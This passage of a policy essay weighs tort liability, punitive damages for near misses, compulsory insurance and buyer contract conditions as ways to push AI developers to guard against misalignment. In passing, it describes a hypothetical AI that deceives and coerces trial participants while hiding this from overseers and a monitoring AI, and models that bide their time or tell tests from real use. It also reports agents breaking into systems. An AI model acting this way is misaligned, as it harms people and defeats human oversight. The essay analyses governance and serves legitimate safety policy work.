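| Precautions | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected loss |
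| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive precautions are easily the best for society. Under strict liability, however, the basic ones are the cheapest for the developer. Including its expected loss, they cost it $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced ones and $205 million for the comprehensive ones.

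Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, because a developer that takes enough care keeps its $5 billion. This holds if courts require the advanced precautions, since the developer can buy them for $50 million and owe nothing, which is better than the $60 million alternative. But if courts require the comprehensive precautions, the developer will choose the basic ones and risk bankruptcy. A developer whose estimates are a hundred times lower expects to lose only $1 million by taking no precautions, so it won't buy even the basic ones under either rule.

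A company that has caused harm and expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose. Ramakrishnan worries that it might gamble on developing AI even faster in the hope of earning enough to survive. Weil (2024) notes in *The limits of liability* that courts may also struggle to collect from a rich foreign developer if it has few assets in the victims' country.

### Paying for a catastrophe that did not happen

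Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by charging developers for catastrophic risks while they can still pay, since nobody can collect damages after human extinction or from a company that a disaster has bankrupted. A misaligned model may first do some smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done much worse. When the victims of this near miss sue, Weil would have the court award punitive damages, on top of compensation for their losses, to cover the larger risk.

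*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) illustrates this with an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in all. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. That $2 billion is divided among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

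Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula for one victim's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, which is $2 billion in the example. CP is the victim's compensatory damages and CT is the total for all victims, so CP / CT is the victim's share, which is 1% in the example. EP is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against this victim's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the injuries.

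If the same deception harmed all 100 participants, EP equals EA and each gets 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million. Suppose instead that the deception harmed only 50 of them, with an elasticity of 1, and the other 50 received a wrong dose because of an ordinary software error, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is then 0.6, so each deceived participant gets about $33 million and each of the others gets about $6.7 million. The total is still $2 billion, and the formula gives most of it to the people whose injuries reveal most about the danger.

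Weil defines CT as the compensable harm one would have expected in advance, but suggests that juries could add up the harm the system actually did, as in the clinical trial example. These measures can lead to very different awards when a near miss is itself unlikely. Suppose the trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong. If the jury uses the actual $10 million, the developer pays $2 billion when the near miss occurs and nothing otherwise, so it expects to pay $200 million for a risk that Weil values at $2 billion. If the jury uses the $1 million expected in advance, the expected payment matches the risk, but the award becomes $20 billion. Rarer near misses require larger awards, which the developer may again be unable to pay.

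Estimating N is harder still. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe and estimate, for each, the chance that the model could do it and the chance that it would. Chances of 10% and 2% would multiply to the 0.2% in the example. Weil admits that this is a formidable problem but says that regulators face it too, and have to solve it before anything has gone wrong. A jury at least knows how one system failed. Its estimate needn't be precise, as long as such estimates aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the award they expect.

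American law would have to change first, because punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness and courts are wary of awards many times the victim's loss. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. Weil thinks courts could drop the recklessness requirement but prefers legislation, because developers could then know the rules before the first case.

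### Doubting the near miss

Weil's framework removes one of the developer's beliefs from the calculation. N is the estimate that a reasonable person with the developer's information would have made, so a developer can't reduce the award by sincerely believing that catastrophe is impossible.

The developer does, however, have to expect a near miss. Suppose each near miss would cost it $2.01 billion, as in the clinical trial example. Spending $20 million on safeguards is then worthwhile if they lower the chance of a near miss by about one percentage point. A developer could believe that they do and still put the chance of catastrophe at zero. Yann LeCun, for instance, doesn't dispute that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, only that the break-in is a sign of something worse. Small incidents happened repeatedly in 2026, so they are much harder to dismiss than a catastrophe that nobody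 has seen.

But a developer that considers catastrophe absurd will probably expect a jury to agree. Suppose it thinks its experts have a 90% chance of persuading the jury that N is zero. The expected award then falls to about $210 million, and the safeguards are worth buying only if they lower the chance of a near miss by nearly ten percentage points. A legislature could reduce this optimism by prescribing by statute how to estimate N, but a few large awards against other companies would probably reduce it faster.

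Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that if liability depends on each company's own view of the risk, the companies that release models most eagerly may be those that judge their models safest, "however irrationally", rather than those whose models are safest. They compare this to the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder in an auction tends to be one who overestimated the prize's value. They see this as a strong reason for rules requiring every company to take precautions, whatever it thinks of the risk.

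Weil responds by proposing compulsory insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities. But a duty to insure applies before any harm, so Weil is conceding that liability after harm is not enough by itself.

### Centrepiece or gap-filler

Weil agrees with van der Merwe and colleagues that AI governance needs both liability and regulation, but they disagree about which should come first. Van der Merwe and colleagues would use tort law to fill the gap until there is proper regulation and to support it afterwards. Courts can adapt to a new technology case by case, and companies may find it harder to win over many courts than one agency. Courts also treat a breach of safety rules as strong evidence of negligence, so a company that breaks a rule risks damages as well as a fine. But lawsuits can take years, and most end in settlements that create no precedent.

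Weil thinks prescriptive rules work well for spreading precautions that everyone already knows about. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so developers need a reason to invent better precautions. Strict liability gives them a stronger reason than negligence, which requires only reasonable care. This is a good argument for applying strict liability to developers that are worried about harm. But a developer that isn't worried has no reason to invent precautions and may not even adopt the familiar ones, so regulation has to come first for that developer.

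### Fewer incidents, or fewer visible ones

Large awards for near misses could lead developers to eliminate small incidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil's formula partly guards against this. If a developer reduces the number of injured participants from 100 to 10 but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, each victim receives $200 million instead of $20 million, and the total stays at $2 billion. But if the developer prevents every injury, nobody can sue, and it avoids the whole $2 billion even though the 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe remains.

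A model might also avoid causing small harms while it waits for a chance to cause a larger one. Weil acknowledges that the framework fails where small harms are unlikely to occur first as warnings, or where the cheapest ways to prevent small harms do little to prevent large ones, but sees no strong reason to expect either. Some models can tell tests from real use, which is some reason to expect that warnings will be unlikely.

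Liability can also discourage a developer from investigating its models for dangers. Investigations create records that a victim's lawyers can use to show that the company knew of a danger, which may expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling in AI, where society relies on developers to discover the risks. Strict liability would not solve this problem, because proof that a model caused harm would become even more damaging to the company.

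Cybersecurity offers some evidence of how liability affects companies' safety practices. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a 2002 California law that required companies to report breaches of personal information. Customers sued, and legal costs became a large part of what a breach cost. A 2015 study put them at $1.07 million for the average breached firm, compared with $990,000 for detecting and investigating the breach and $170,000 for notifying people. Companies bought insurance against the lawsuits, but many did little to improve their security.

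Companies got better at defending themselves in court after cyberattacks. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) describe how companies brought in lawyers soon after an attack to keep information out of later lawsuits. The lawyers sometimes didn't want a record of which safeguards had been in place, so insurers struggled to learn which ones worked. Congress didn't pass a broad law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report attacks until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require incident reports, audits and tests of AI now.

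The comparison with cyberattacks is inexact because they come from outsiders who adapt to each defence, and they hit thousands of companies that have little expertise. A frontier developer controls the model that misbehaves and knows far more about it than a retailer knows about hackers, so damages ought to influence the developer more. But it has just as much reason as those companies do to avoid recording awkward findings.

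Legislators could reduce that temptation. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that didn't take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm it caused, or that never hired independent investigators. But a developer would pay these damages only after an injury and a successful lawsuit, so one that expects neither still has no reason to investigate. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully solve the problem, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate.

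### Where the law stands

The first large group of American lawsuits over general-purpose models concerns chatbots' effects on their users. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her teenage son killed himself, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several similar ones, without disclosing the terms. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged his suicide. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered that the model had passed thorough testing. By the end of 2025, half a dozen other suits against the company contained similar allegations.

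These cases give developers a reason to test for harms to users, whatever they think about loss of control. They are less helpful for predicting what a court would do if an agent attacked a stranger's computers. Members of Congress have begun to address that with bills such as the draft SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hashim and colleagues count it among the strongest AI bills yet. A developer could dispute in court that an action was "unintended" by arguing, as LeCun did about OpenAI's agents, that the model did exactly what people asked of it. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, October 2026).

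Other proposals would limit lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some suits over errors in professional work if they published technical details of their models. Connecticut's pilot scheme would give audited companies an advantage in court. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Since most American tort law is state law, a broad override could block many tort claims. Weil wants any federal safety law to expressly preserve them.

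Van der Merwe and colleagues oppose a broad, unconditional liability shield like the one websites have for what their users post. They are also cautious about shields for companies that meet certain standards, because a protected company has less reason to do more than the standards require.

A conditional shield could still influence a dismissive developer. In the running example, the developer expects a catastrophe to cost it only $1 million in damages, so it would gain little from protection against those damages. But it may expect a steady stream of ordinary lawsuits over bad advice or distressed users. If a law protected it from those lawsuits in return for thorough misalignment tests, the developer might accept without changing its mind about misalignment. However, people with ordinary injuries would lose some of their right to sue.

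The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims must prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned. A company can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, except in countries that rule this out. A developer's private doubts about a risk don't help it, because this defense depends on the scientific knowledge available to anyone.

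Only individuals can claim under the directive, for death, injury, damage to private property or lost personal data, so the companies affected by the PyPI attack could not use it. The model was also in a test rather than on the market. The EU had planned a second directive to make it easier to sue over carelessness with AI, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such rules after this year's incidents with AI agents, including some during testing.

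### Directors, lenders and investors

A developer's managers don't make every decision alone, and others involved, such as the company's lawyers, may take liability more seriously. Ramakrishnan notes that under negligence, lawyers can tell the chief executive that following the best safety practices would help protect the company from ruin. They don't have to win an argument about misalignment first. Under strict liability they can't make the same case, because careful companies also have to pay for harm they cause.

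Directors have their own reputations and sometimes their own money at risk. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who made no good-faith effort to oversee the company's central risks. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's shareholders accused its board of having no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety. A judge let the case proceed in 2021, and the directors settled for $237.5 million. Their insurers paid, which somewhat weakens the deterrent. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could make directors and officers personally liable for a catastrophe if the company had never hired independent investigators. A director who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but possible may then prefer to hire the investigators rather than risk personal assets.

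Investors can turn a distant risk into an immediate cost. In the running example, an investor who accepts the experts' estimates would value the developer at $80 million more with the safeguards than without them, assuming strict liability and a company able to pay. A developer about to sell shares could gain by spending $20 million on the safeguards, even if it thought the investor was wrong about the risk. But people who buy shares in an AI developer tend to be optimistic about it, and if enough of them dismiss the risk, going without the safeguards won't lower the share price.

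Lenders may be harder to persuade, because they get no share of the profits if the developer succeeds. Suppose a catastrophe would wipe out a $2.5 billion loan. Using the experts' estimates, the lender's expected loss is $25 million without safeguards and $5 million with them. The $20 million difference equals the cost of the safeguards, so the lender would benefit from insisting on them if the loan were larger. The loan agreement could let the lender demand repayment if the developer drops the safeguards, even if no one has been harmed.

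Shareholders and lenders may soon have more reason to ask about a company's liability for AI harm. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Without insurance, a company has to pay damages with money that would otherwise go to its owners and creditors.

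## Compulsory insurance

If the law required developers to have liability insurance before training or releasing frontier models, a developer would have to find an underwriter willing to cover it, regardless of its own beliefs about misalignment. The premium would depend on the underwriter's estimate of the risk, and the developer would pay it whether or not any harm occurred.

In the running example, insurance for the full $10 billion harm would cost $80 million less with the safeguards than without them, if premiums equal the expected claims under the experts' estimates. The safeguards cost $20 million, so even a developer that dismisses the risk would buy them.

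Now suppose the policy pays out at most $1 billion. The safeguards then cut the premium by only $8 million. The developer is still liable for the other $9 billion, but its own risk estimates are a hundred times lower than the experts', so reducing that liability is worth only another $0.7 million to it, and it doesn't buy the safeguards.

Real premiums also have to cover an insurer's costs, profit and uncertainty. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the usual target for claims at 40% to 60% of premiums. If claims take half, the savings double:

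| Most the insurer would pay | Premium saved by installing safeguards, if premiums equal expected claims | The same, if premiums are twice expected claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $300 million | $2.4 million | $4.8 million |
| $1 billion | $8 million | $16 million |
| $2 billion | $16 million | $32 million |
| $2.5 billion | $20 million | $40 million |
| $10 billion | $80 million | $160 million |

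So the law would have to require cover of somewhere between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion before the developer broke even on the safeguards.

All these discounts depend on the insurer being able to tell whether the safeguards are in place, so insurers send inspectors. They also make some precautions a condition of cover. Many cyber insurers, for instance, won't cover a company that lets staff log in with only a password. An insurer can refuse a client altogether. CSIS gives an example from 2012, when American and European sanctions cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the ships couldn't unload, and Iran's exports plummeted. Under a compulsory scheme, a developer that no insurer would cover would have to stop work or change its practices.

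Insurance may do harm if the insurer can't see the safeguards, because insured people have less reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard. Under strict liability, a developer that agreed with the experts would have bought the safeguards to avoid $80 million in expected damages. With full cover at a flat premium of $60 million, the safeguards would save it nothing, so it might not buy them. A dismissive developer, which thought the safeguards would save it only $0.8 million in damages, would have little reason to buy them without insurance and none with it.

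### The most optimistic developer goes first

Suppose five developers each have a model with a 1% risk of causing the $10 billion harm, and each would have to pay for that harm. They estimate the risk at 2%, 1.4%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%, so their average estimate is correct. Each thinks that $20 million of safeguards would remove four-fifths of the risk. Four of them buy the safeguards. The developer with the 0.1% estimate expects the safeguards to save it only $8 million in damages, so it doesn't buy them and can release its model sooner.

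The developer that gets furthest ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, even if developers as a group have no bias. This is the winner's curse, which van der Merwe and colleagues also raised as an objection to relying on liability. Experience soon corrects the error for common accidents, but a company can underestimate the risk of a rare catastrophe for years without finding out. Trout adds that AI start-ups probably are biased towards underestimating danger, because venture capitalists reward founders who take large risks and grow fast.

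The same optimism would keep the fifth developer from buying insurance voluntarily, so the law has to require it. Research on households and managers finds that people tend to buy too little insurance against rare disasters, partly because they treat very small probabilities as zero. A company that a catastrophe would bankrupt has another reason not to buy insurance, because it would mostly cover losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

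But insurers can suffer from the winner's curse too. A developer that has to buy insurance will look for the lowest quote, which may come from whichever underwriter most underestimates the risk. Trout thinks established insurers have learned to guard against this by charging more when a risk is uncertain, but expects insurers entering a new market to underprice their policies to win clients and collect data. A developer that can no longer rely on its own estimate of the risk could then look for an insurer that shares that estimate. Much of the design of a compulsory scheme is meant to prevent this.

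### When insurers reduce harm

Trout has developed the most detailed framework for deciding when insurance makes an industry safer. Trout is now a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI and would presumably benefit if governments took up the idea. Trout did the research before joining, and AIUC did not fund it.

In this framework, insurance can reduce harm only where something already makes companies less careful than they should be. The standard example is being judgment-proof, which means being unable to pay the damages a court might award. Weil gives this problem a lot of weight. Trout gives it less, at least for the largest companies. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $20 billion bill would not have bankrupted them, though it might have bankrupted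 several start-ups. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

Trout finds stronger distortions in the competition between developers. Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, so companies competing for market share have a reason to fix that, but little reason to spend money on preventing a catastrophe that may never happen. Safety research also helps competitors who didn't pay for it, and one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. An insurer that covered the whole industry would gain from research that made any of its clients safer, so it would have more reason than any single developer to fund that research.

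Whether insurers correct these distortions depends on the clients, the risk, the insurer and the market. Trout expects them to try hardest when they have a few large clients, since inspecting one company with a $2 billion policy costs much less than inspecting a thousand small ones. Large possible losses also give insurers a reason to try, because they can't wait for a catastrophe and adjust their prices afterwards. Specialised insurers have done better than general ones, and so have mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders.

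Pollution insurance fits this pattern. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks tended to reduce harm. For AI, Trout concludes that insurers could do the most good by covering catastrophes that hurt people other than the developer's customers, which include many of the harms a misaligned model might cause. The argument is mostly theoretical, and Trout doesn't estimate how much safer insurance would make AI.

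### What a law should require

An insurance mandate could easily be badly designed. Trout imagines one that covers many AI companies and many kinds of harm, sets limits of around $100 million, and lets insurers exclude catastrophes. Insurers would readily sell such policies, do a little modelling and wait to see what claims came in. The largest developers would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A developer that dismissed misalignment would then buy insurance from its own subsidiary, at a price based on its own estimate of the risk.

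Trout recommends a narrower law with much higher limits. It would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to catastrophes listed in the law. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, without the usual exclusions for events such as the failure of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a high financial rating and could not be a captive, meaning an insurer owned by the companies it insures.

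Few insurers would volunteer for this, so Trout would have the government encourage developers to form a mutual. If they didn't, the government would require insurers to provide the cover jointly through a pool called a joint underwriting association. Either way, there would probably be only one insurer, so developers couldn't shop around.

Trout prefers the mutual, expecting it to charge less and spend more on prevention. A mutual would work well on a developer that thinks its own models are safe but doubts its competitors', because the developer would be paying for its competitors' accidents and would want them inspected. It would work badly if most of its owners thought nobody's models were dangerous, since they would have little reason to make it charge for the risk. If the purpose is to stop relying on developers' beliefs, the joint pool looks like the better first choice.

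Weil would replace the independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act with insurers. An insurer could hire the same specialists to examine a developer, but unlike an auditor working for the developer, it would lose money if they missed something. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, which it already knows how to do. Policies would run for a year and cover everything the developer does. The insurer would reassess the risk if there was a new frontier training run, if the developer decided to publish a model's weights, or if abilities appeared beyond those already tested.

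Weil concedes that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer, like a developer, can be unable to pay damages that large. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out.

Weil also argues that precautions against insurable losses, such as containing models properly during tests, largely prevent catastrophes as well. That is plausible, but a developer will spend only as much on these precautions as the insurable losses justify. In the running example, the safeguards would reduce the whole $10 billion risk, but a developer required to carry a $1 billion policy still wouldn't buy them.

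Rules on insurers' capital don't fully solve this problem. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. If the example's probabilities are annual and the insurer has no other business, it would have to hold $10 billion against a 1% risk but nothing against a 0.2% risk, which is below the 0.5% threshold. The insurer would have a strong reason to demand safeguards, but it might be unable to compensate victims if those safeguards failed.

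### What insurers will cover now

Most insurers are trying to cover less AI risk. CSIS counted more than 60 that asked American state regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude AI from policies. One proposed exclusion, from the insurer W.R. Berkley, applies to claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover because a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was involved. Some insurers may never use the permission, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. In July the Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard wording for American policies, confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face.

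*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that some insurers expressly cover certain failures, such as a chatbot's false statements or a model's gradual loss of accuracy. Other losses might come under older policies that don't mention AI, and insurers are excluding a third group. The comparison relies on insurers' public materials, so it doesn't show which claims they would pay. Older policies may not help much with misaligned agents. CSIS notes that a policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue agent does.

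Leung and colleagues identify one problem as new, which is that thousands of companies now rely on the same few models, so a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers normally pool losses that happen independently, so that each year's premiums cover that year's claims. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged in 2025 that generative AI violated three of the nine standard criteria for an insurable risk, including a limit on the largest possible loss and enough information for the insurer to know what it is covering.

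Trout accepts that pooling won't work well for AI catastrophes. There are perhaps five frontier developers to insure, which is too few to spread the risk. In Trout's view, compulsory cover helps because it gives an insurer so much to lose that it studies the risk and watches its clients closely.

Insurers don't yet sell enough cover for that. The specialist insurers Armilla and AIUC offer up to $25 million and $50 million per client, respectively. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and both it and Anthropic have reportedly explored setting up captive insurers. Insurers told Trout that a few might sell catastrophe cover of a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Trout expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million, although the largest corporate insurance programmes, for risks such as airlines and nuclear plants,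 suggest a ceiling of up to $20 billion.

High premiums could partly make up for low coverage limits. If an insurer charged 10% of a $500 million limit to a developer without safeguards and 6% to one with them, the difference would be $20 million, which is what the safeguards cost. But a law that immediately required $2 billion of cover would in effect ban frontier development, unless it also created an insurer to provide that cover.

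### Nuclear power

Compulsory insurance has a precedent in the US nuclear industry. In the 1950s insurers would not cover reactors at a price electricity companies could afford, and the companies would not build them without cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, specified who would be liable for an accident, and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge to the premium where it finds problems. Trout reports that the pool's ratings of plants correlate with the federal regulator's findings.

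The pool also seems to have estimated the risk better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums that insurers expected one serious accident in about 400 years of running a reactor. The government's latest estimate, from 1975, was one in 20,000 years. When regulators reviewed the record in 1992, the insurers' figure was much closer. Some of the insurers' caution may have been hindsight, since the study came out two years after Three Mile Island, and some may have been a charge for uncertainty. But a nuclear operator who believed the official figure still had to pay a premium based on a risk fifty times higher.

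Three Mile Island is evidence on the other side, because the plant was already insured by the pool. Only after the accident did the operators set up a mutual and a serious inspection system of their own. Since 1975 every operator had also been liable for a share of the damage from a major accident at anyone's plant. Weil suggests a similar arrangement for AI, to cover losses too large for insurers and give developers a financial interest in each other's safety. Trout points out that this liability didn't get nuclear operators to police one another until a reactor had melted down. They owed nothing until there was an accident, so the liability, like any penalty for harm, had little effect on people who didn't expect an accident.

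CSIS doubts that the Act would transfer easily to AI. The Act covers roughly a hundred reactors at known sites under a single regulator. A reactor accident happens in one place, whereas a faulty AI model might cause losses in thousands of businesses at once. This is a strong objection to using the Act's approach to insure every company that uses AI, but a weaker one to insuring developers, who are fewer than the reactors and just as easy to find. The nuclear pool has barely raised its maximum cover since 1957, after adjusting for inflation, and that limit is harder to overcome.

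### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a more discouraging precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers built a profitable business without doing much for their clients' security. According to CSIS's summary of their work, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed clients for ransoms, which arguably helped finance more attacks.

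Insurers could make money this way because they can profit from a risk without reducing it. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, claims came to only 32.4% of cyber premiums, a smaller share than in earlier years. Trout cites this as evidence that insurers priced the risk well overall, and notes that they also kept limits low and excluded many kinds of catastrophe. When claims jumped in 2020 and 2021, insurers raised prices.

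Some dispute that the record is so poor. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI blog, credits insurers' questionnaires and discounts with raising security across whole industries and recommends the same approach for AI, but offers no data. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues more modestly that cyber insurers have recently begun to improve. They now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire, and have agreed on a few basic controls that every client must have. According to CSIS, the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature commercially.

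A compulsory scheme for frontier developers would avoid some of these problems. The insurer would have a handful of very large clients rather than thousands of small ones, and it could not exclude catastrophes from coverage. But it might know even less about its clients than cyber insurers did about theirs. The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate the latest models, partly because developers restrict access to the most dangerous ones. The law would have to give the insurer a right to test the models.

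### Pricing without a record of losses

Insurers don't have decades of claims from AI catastrophes on which to base premiums. Weil replies that they covered satellites and reactors before any had failed. An insurer can set a price at which it is willing to take a risk without knowing the exact probability of a loss, and it can charge more when it knows less. Developers would then pay more to insure models that are hard to evaluate, and could lower the premium by making them easier to evaluate. Trout adds that AI is in one way easier to assess than nuclear power was, because testers can attack a model cheaply and often but can't cause a meltdown to test a reactor.

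Insurers do badly with risks they haven't thought of. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and afterwards the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes from this that a law should name the catastrophes that must be insured and require insurers to keep looking for new ones. Naming loss of control in the law would at least require underwriters to price it.

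An underwriter might still agree with Yann LeCun and charge the developer in the example next to nothing, in which case the developer would not buy the safeguards. Trout counts it as an advantage that insurers will spend less on a risk if it turns out to be negligible. But ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the risk is negligible. If the annual risk were 1%, an insurer would still have about a 90% chance of getting through those years without a claim. During that time, its managers would be under pressure to cut prices, and those who did might have left before the catastrophe happened.

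### Ticking boxes

An insurer may settle for precautions that are easy to check. It can quickly confirm that a developer has a written incident plan or has installed a particular filter, but finding out whether the developer searched hard for misaligned behaviour takes much longer. When insurers can't judge a client's precautions, they base premiums on things like its size and the industries it serves. Trout argues that even these premiums would help, because a developer would pay more as it deployed its models more widely, which might slow the race a little. But they would give the developer no reason to install safeguards, since doing so wouldn't change the premium.

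Liability insurers can also save money by helping clients win lawsuits rather than by preventing harm, as cyber insurers sometimes did by supplying lawyers who kept awkward findings out of the record. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with others in its industry, so a single insurer covering every developer could reduce all its clients' liability by keeping industry standards low. It might even oppose a developer that wanted to raise them.

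For this reason Trout would combine compulsory insurance with strict liability, under which low industry standards are no defence, and with laws that force companies to disclose incidents. Ramakrishnan's main argument for negligence is that a company facing bankruptcy has too little to lose under strict liability. That argument is much weaker when an insurer covers the company's liability, at least up to the policy limit. The insurer would then have more to gain from testing the model, or paying someone to search it for faults, than from collecting certificates.

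## Safety conditions set by buyers

A customer can refuse to buy a model until the developer shows that it has run a particular test or installed a particular safeguard. This needs no new law, and nobody has to suffer harm first. A developer that doesn't comply loses the sale, whether or not it thinks the requirement is useful.

In the running example, the developer expects $20 million of safeguards to save it only $0.8 million in damages. Suppose a buyer offers it a $200 million contract, at a 15% profit margin, on condition that it installs the safeguards. Refusing would cost the developer $30 million in profit, so it installs them and comes out $10 million ahead. At this margin, any contract worth more than about $133 million would cover the cost of the safeguards.

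Buyers with smaller contracts can get the same result together, because the developer pays for the safeguards once and can show them to everyone. But they have to ask for the same thing. In millions of dollars:

| Buyers | Profit at stake | Cost if all accept the same safeguards | Cost if each wants different ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One, with a $200 million contract | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Three, with $200 million each | 90 | 20 | 60 |
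| One, with a $50 million contract | 7.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Three, with $50 million each | 22.5 | 20 | 60 |

If three buyers with $50 million contracts all require the same $20 million safety programme, the developer will adopt it to keep the $22.5 million of profit it earns from them. If each buyer requires a different $20 million programme, the developer will refuse all three, because each programme costs more than the $7.5 million of profit from that buyer's contract.

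The developer must also believe that the buyer would leave if its safety conditions were refused. If the developer thinks the chance that the $200 million buyer will leave is less than two-thirds, it will refuse them. The threat is harder to believe because only a handful of companies sell frontier models, so a buyer who wants the best one has few alternatives.

### What governments ask for

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued by the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, sets two conditions for US agencies to include in their contracts for large language models. A model must be truthful when users ask for facts, and it must be politically neutral. Agencies must also ask each seller for its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card.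 These cards often summarise how the developer trained the model, which risks it identified and how the model scored in tests.

A developer that tested for misalignment could describe the results in the card, but one that thinks the risk is imaginary can hand over a card that doesn't mention it. Agencies may ask for more detail, but Vought tells them to focus on what bears directly on truthfulness and neutrality. The memorandum doesn't bind national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

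The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, has since written a broader clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a seller must tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, makes its outputs more biased or degrades its performance. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and may stop using the model at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that sellers have 72 hours to report a material violation and that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service.

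"Safety" is broad enough to cover misalignment, so the government could test for it under this clause even if the developer thought the testing pointless. But the government may never use that right, and the clause doesn't require the developer to look for misalignment itself. The duty to give notice applies when safeguards get weaker, so a developer that never had safeguards against misalignment has nothing to report.

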